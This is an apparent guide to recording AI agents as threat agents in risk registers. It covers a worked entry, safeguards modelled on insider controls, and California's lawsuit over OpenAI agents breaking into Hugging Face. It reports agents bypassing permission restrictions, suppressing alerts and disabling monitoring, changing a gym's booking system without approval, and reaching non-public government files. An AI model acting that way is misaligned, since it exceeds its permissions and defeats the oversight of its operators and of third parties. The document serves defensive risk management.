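Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Under *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven has an average of 1.17, close to the minimum. The framework therefore also keeps the highest single score.

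Two institutions that choose their own weights can reach different decisions about the same agent. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes extra controls at a score of 2.5 and calls that threshold provisional. An agent with 3 for autonomy, 3 for reversibility, 2 for spread of damage and 1 for policy change scores 2.25 with equal weights, which falls below the threshold. An institution that gives 40 percent each to autonomy and reversibility, and 10 percent each to the others, would score the same agent at 2.7 and apply the extra controls.

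The scoring method is based on consensus, existing frameworks and managers' judgement. These may be reasonable grounds, but they don't show that agents with higher scores cause more harm. Showing that would require scoring many agents in advance, counting the incidents each one causes over the following year, and comparing the counts with the scores.

There is little evidence even for the earlier step of finding threats. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to one company's system for processing emails and writing market reports, then surveyed seven of its developers. The methods identified different threats and gave limited support for finding risks from suppliers and human behaviour. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that such methods have had limited testing in real settings.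 Their study covers one company and doesn't examine scoring, so it can't show whether any of the six schemes works.

A company can at least test its FAIR estimate of 24 attempts in a year by comparing it with its logs. It can't test a score of 7.7 this way, because the score doesn't predict anything that the company could check in the logs.

### The completed register entry

NIST's guidance on risk registers recommends documenting the likelihood and impact of threat events so that managers can compare and prioritise them. The assistant's entry should also record the inputs to the likelihood estimate, because the next analyst will need to replace them one at a time.

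OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after significant changes to its design or to known threats, and at regular intervals. The entry below makes those triggers specific and assumes that the company has run the 600 trials.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | During an ordinary task, the assistant gets past a restriction and opens or changes something outside its permissions |
| Threat agent | The assistant, with no attacker involved |
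| Accountable person | Head of engineering |
| Intent | Goal-directed, no hostile aim found |
| Capability and access | Rated separately for this model version and set of tools |
| Inputs, all assumed | 240,000 tasks a year; 2% restricted; 0.5% of those attempted; 10% of attempts successful |
| Expected frequency | 24 attempts and 2.4 successes a year with the current version |
| Allowance for updates | 5% chance of a tenfold attempt rate, also assumed, which raises the average to 3.48 successes |
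| Range | 0.12 to 14.4 successes a year with the current version; about 24 after a harmful update |
| Test evidence | No attempts in 600 independent restricted trials; 95% upper bound of about 0.5% |
| Likelihood level | Moderate, from NIST's non-adversarial scale and its standard table |
| Impact and risk | Moderate impact, moderate risk |
| Expected cost | $14,400 a year, or about $20,900 with the allowance for updates |
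| Main uncertainties | Whether the assistant behaves in real use as it did in the trials; whether the logs catch every attempt; how likely a harmful update is |
| Effect of safeguards | Estimate again after each one, because the assistant may find another way |
| Review at once | After a new model version, tool or standing instruction; after seven attempts in a month; after any exposure of customers' data; after a credible report of similar behaviour by the same model |
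| Review in any case | By March 2027 |

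## Choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility

The software company's register lists its AI assistant as a threat agent with a moderate risk, and the head of engineering has to choose safeguards. The assistant already has legitimate access to the company's systems, so the measures that companies use against insiders are a better starting point than the usual measures for ordinary software. Updates, backups and a support contract don't stop an assistant that is working correctly from opening a folder it shouldn't.

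| Measure | For an employee | For the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Own account | Own account, with a task number for each copy |
| Minimal permissions | Access for the job | Access for the task, ending with the task |
| Approval for serious actions | A second signature | A person's approval, which the tool enforces |
| Activity records | Logs, and an interview if something goes wrong | Logs that the assistant can't change |
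| Vetting | Identity, references, criminal record | No equivalent; tests of the current version come closest |
| Deterrence | Discipline, prosecution | Little reason to expect any effect |
| Warning signs | Unusual hours, debts, grievances | Refused requests, failing tasks, unfamiliar tools |

### Safeguards that carry over

The first four measures in the table also appear in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies co-wrote.

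If the assistant has its own account, the company can see who did what and can suspend the assistant without locking anyone else out. The guidance also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and blocking any agent that isn't on it.

A company can apply minimal permissions more strictly to software than to people. The guidance recommends credentials that expire when a task ends. Few employees would tolerate requesting access dozens of times a day, but software can do it automatically. The company's systems should check permission at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up may keep access it should have lost. The agent should also be unable to change its own permissions.

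Approval takes people's time, so the company has to choose which actions require it. The guidance suggests requiring it where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or the operator should make that choice, not the agent.

Suppose the company requires approval for 1 percent of the assistant's 20,000 monthly tasks, and each decision takes two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. That costs $4,800 a year. Exposure of customer data accounts for $9,600 of the assistant's expected yearly loss of $14,400, so the approval requirement pays for itself if it prevents half of those exposures. Requiring approval for 20 percent of tasks would cost $96,000 a year, far more than the expected loss. The approver would also get about 190 requests every working day and would probably stop reading them.

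Approval works only if the tool cannot act without it. QA, a training company, warns that some agents have an auto-run setting that skips permission prompts to save time.

The guidance uses an invented example to show why activity records need protection. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance therefore recommends denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. According to California's lawsuit, described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

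### Safeguards that depend on a person

Vetting an employee stays useful for years because the person who starts work is the one the company checked, but tests of the assistant may be out of date after the next update. The company can still vet the supplier, for example by asking where data goes and how much notice customers get before an update.

Disciplining an employee works partly because other employees see what happened. Suspending one copy of the assistant doesn't change how the other copies behave, and a replacement copy is just as likely to do the same thing unless somebody changes its model, instructions or tools.

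Warning signs for an AI agent include a sudden rise in refused requests and a task that keeps failing, which is how most of the 2026 break-ins during tests began. Signs that may be used to monitor employees are less useful here. These include logins at three in the morning, because an agent can work at any hour, and resignation, debt or a lost promotion, because an agent has no salary or career.

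The joint guidance acknowledges that rules designed for people don't always work for AI agents, and it advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The software company's assistant runs code and can access customers' data, so its current use already goes beyond that advice.

### Who treats AI systems as insiders

Google DeepMind's June 2026 framework called AI agents "potential insider threats", as Rowe (2026) reported in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), also argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control.

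Nadella repeated the advice in an interview shown at a Commonwealth Bank conference in Sydney on 18 November. According to AAP's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026), he applied it this time to "some of these models" and said companies also have to manage outside attackers.

This argument depends on what the AI system can access, so a company can accept it without deciding what goals its AI system has. The argument also separates skill from authority. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares the AI system to a brilliant analyst whom a company would not allow to sign payments from its treasury account. Microsoft sells both AI services and security products, so it profits when customers use AI and pay to contain it, but the argument doesn't depend on those products.

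An analyst who writes "insider" in the register still has to record whether the AI system is a path or the threat agent, because the word can mean either. The joint guidance uses "insider threat" for a compromised agent that a malicious actor exploits, which makes the system a path. Nadella's version also covers an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, which makes the system the threat agent.

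QA makes an argument similar to Nadella's in a sponsored post on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers. Because the post is sponsored, it isn't evidence of ISACA's own position. QA argues that an AI system needs no motive to cause a catastrophe, only excessive permissions, poor oversight and exposure to manipulated material. The post gives no figures for AI incidents.

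The most widely quoted figures come from a survey by Trellix, a company that sells security software. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 78 percent of the 600 chief information security officers surveyed, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees, include "AI agents and machine identities" in their definition of insider risk. A machine identity can be an ordinary automated account, such as one that runs a nightly backup, so a respondent could have included such accounts for years without thinking about AI. Pogorelec does not give the exact survey questions.

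Respondents at 95 percent of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any linked incident and doesn't show how many were serious. Among the 587 companies that had an insider incident, AI or autonomous systems accounted for 28 percent of incidents on average, careless or accidental actions by people for 43 percent, and deliberate abuse for 29 percent. Trellix stands to gain from concern about these figures, and its security chief responded to them by recommending that companies build AI-based security operations.

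Counting AI systems as insiders hasn't always led to action. The survey also found that 52 percent of companies had no insider-risk strategy in operation. If both figures cover all 600 respondents, at least 30 percent of the companies count AI agents or machine identities as insiders but have no such strategy in operation.

Respondents also estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. The software company's assistant handles about 400 tasks in that time. The joint guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, which is a better safeguard for this assistant than waiting for an investigator.

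### The objection that AI agents only inherit risk

Not everyone agrees that AI agents belong on the list of threat agents. The opinion piece *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) presents the opposing view that agents only amplify the danger already present in overly broad permissions and unprotected data. On this view, a company should fix its permissions instead of adding software to the list.

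Much of this objection is right. The joint guidance states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Following the objection would also direct money towards measures that work against people as well as software. The objection can be tested on cases where the agent did something that no permission covered.

| Case | Did a permission cover the action? | Would tighter permissions have prevented it? |
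|---|---|---|
| An attacker misuses a purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments (an invented example in the joint guidance) | Yes | Yes |
| The dental practice's agent uses an old account | It could read the file with the password, but nobody had given it the account | Yes, if it couldn't read the file |
| Irregular's research agent opens a restricted report through a flaw | No, the document system had refused it | Only by also limiting its internet access or its freedom to run code |
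| An AI assistant breaks a gym's booking rules | No | Only by withholding access it needed to make bookings |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the Australian gym case on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. A user asked an AI assistant to book classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A review of the user's own permissions would probably have found nothing wrong, since an assistant that books classes needs access to the booking system.

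In June 2026, an AI agent assigned to research public information about government spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. Pogorelec reports that it reached non-public files, though apparently no personal medical information.

AI agents belong in the risk analysis even if they inherited weaknesses already present in the gym's and the government's systems, because every threat agent depends on a weakness that somebody else left. A risk analysis lists burglars even when a window has been left unlocked, because their number and skill affect how soon one of them finds it. If AI agents amplify existing risks, as Cosgrove's article says, the analyst has to raise the likelihood and needs an entry for the AI system to explain why.

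The objection is therefore right about what to fix first, but it doesn't justify leaving AI systems off the list. The software company should close the old shared folder before it buys anything to monitor the assistant. It should also require approval before the assistant changes anything on another organisation's website, because the company can't repair weaknesses in systems it doesn't own.

### Naming an accountable person

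The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for AI agents in their policies. Every entry in the register therefore needs to name a person who can pause the AI system, limit its permissions and pay for safeguards. Naming the "IT department" isn't enough, because everyone in the department can assume somebody else is responsible.

ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* recommends recording each agent's owner, purpose, risk level, approved tools, data access and model version, and how to withdraw its access. Instructions for withdrawing access matter when the owner is away and somebody else has to stop the agent.

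If the engineering department chose the assistant and sets its permissions, the head of engineering is a better choice for the accountable role than the head of security, who can advise. Making the head of security accountable would put the blame on somebody with little control over the risk. Companies may still be tempted to name the head of security in every row. In Trellix's survey, 92 percent of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69 percent worried about their own liability.

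An incident can also need an accountable person in each of two organisations. In the gym case, the assistant's user was accountable for what it was asked to do, and the gym was accountable for a booking system that let one customer's software remove another customer. The gym's register should list such an assistant as an external threat agent, even though the customer who sent it was honest.

The supplier's promises don't remove the need for an owner. Nadella wrote that companies remain responsible for what AI does on their behalf, whatever assurances a model provider gives. That is sound advice for customers, though it also benefits companies that provide AI, such as his own. A supplier may still be legally responsible for its part in the harm, and listing the AI system as a threat agent does not transfer anyone's liability to it.

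### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone reports that California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

| Statement | Who makes it | Status |
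|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | OpenAI and outside investigators | Established |
| OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards | California | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | California | Allegation |
| Poor security practices made the attack foreseeable | California | Allegation |
| OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law | California | Legal claim for the court to decide |
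| The lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified | OpenAI | Reply to the lawsuit |

Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). His count alone doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

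California's case doesn't depend on a human having directed the attack. Boone says the AI system hacked Hugging Face "on its own", and the state is suing the company that built and tested it. At a press conference, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." An analyst can therefore record OpenAI's agents as the threat agent without contradicting the lawsuit. If California loses, that won't mean the software was liable, because the court might find that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that public nuisance law doesn't cover the case.

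*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This matters for risk registers because an entry that predicts 2.4 successful bypasses a year is evidence that the company foresaw them, and a lawyer may later ask what the company did about it. Leaving the entry out would be a poor defence, since published reports of similar incidents make it hard to claim ignorance. The accountable person should record, with dates, which safeguards the company adopted and which it rejected and why.

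### Mistakes to look for in a review

A colleague who didn't write the register should review it before managers rely on it. These mistakes are easy to make and usually visible in the entries themselves:

- One entry covers all AI. A row called "AI misuse" can't have a meaningful rating, because a scheduling agent, a coding assistant and a criminal's downloaded model differ in skill, access and purpose. The reviewer should ask for a separate row for each scenario.
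- The rating is older than the model. The reviewer should compare the version in the entry with the version now running.
- Outside attackers have disappeared. A company that has just listed its own assistant may forget the people who attack it with AI, or who try to hijack the assistant. AAP reports that Qantas, the Australian airline, faced 2.3 million attempted attacks a month in 2025 and now faces two billion. Such counts include many trivial attempts and don't show how many involve AI, but they are a good reason to keep outsiders on the list.
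- The safeguards work only on people. Annual security training, for example, shouldn't lower the assistant's rating.
- The accountable person can't act. The reviewer can ask the person named in the entry to pause the AI system. If that takes a week of emails, the entry needs another name or the person needs more authority.
- Intent excuses weak permissions. "No hostile aim found" may be accurate, but all 2.4 expected bypasses a year happen without a hostile aim. The reviewer can cover the intent field and check whether the permissions still look acceptable.
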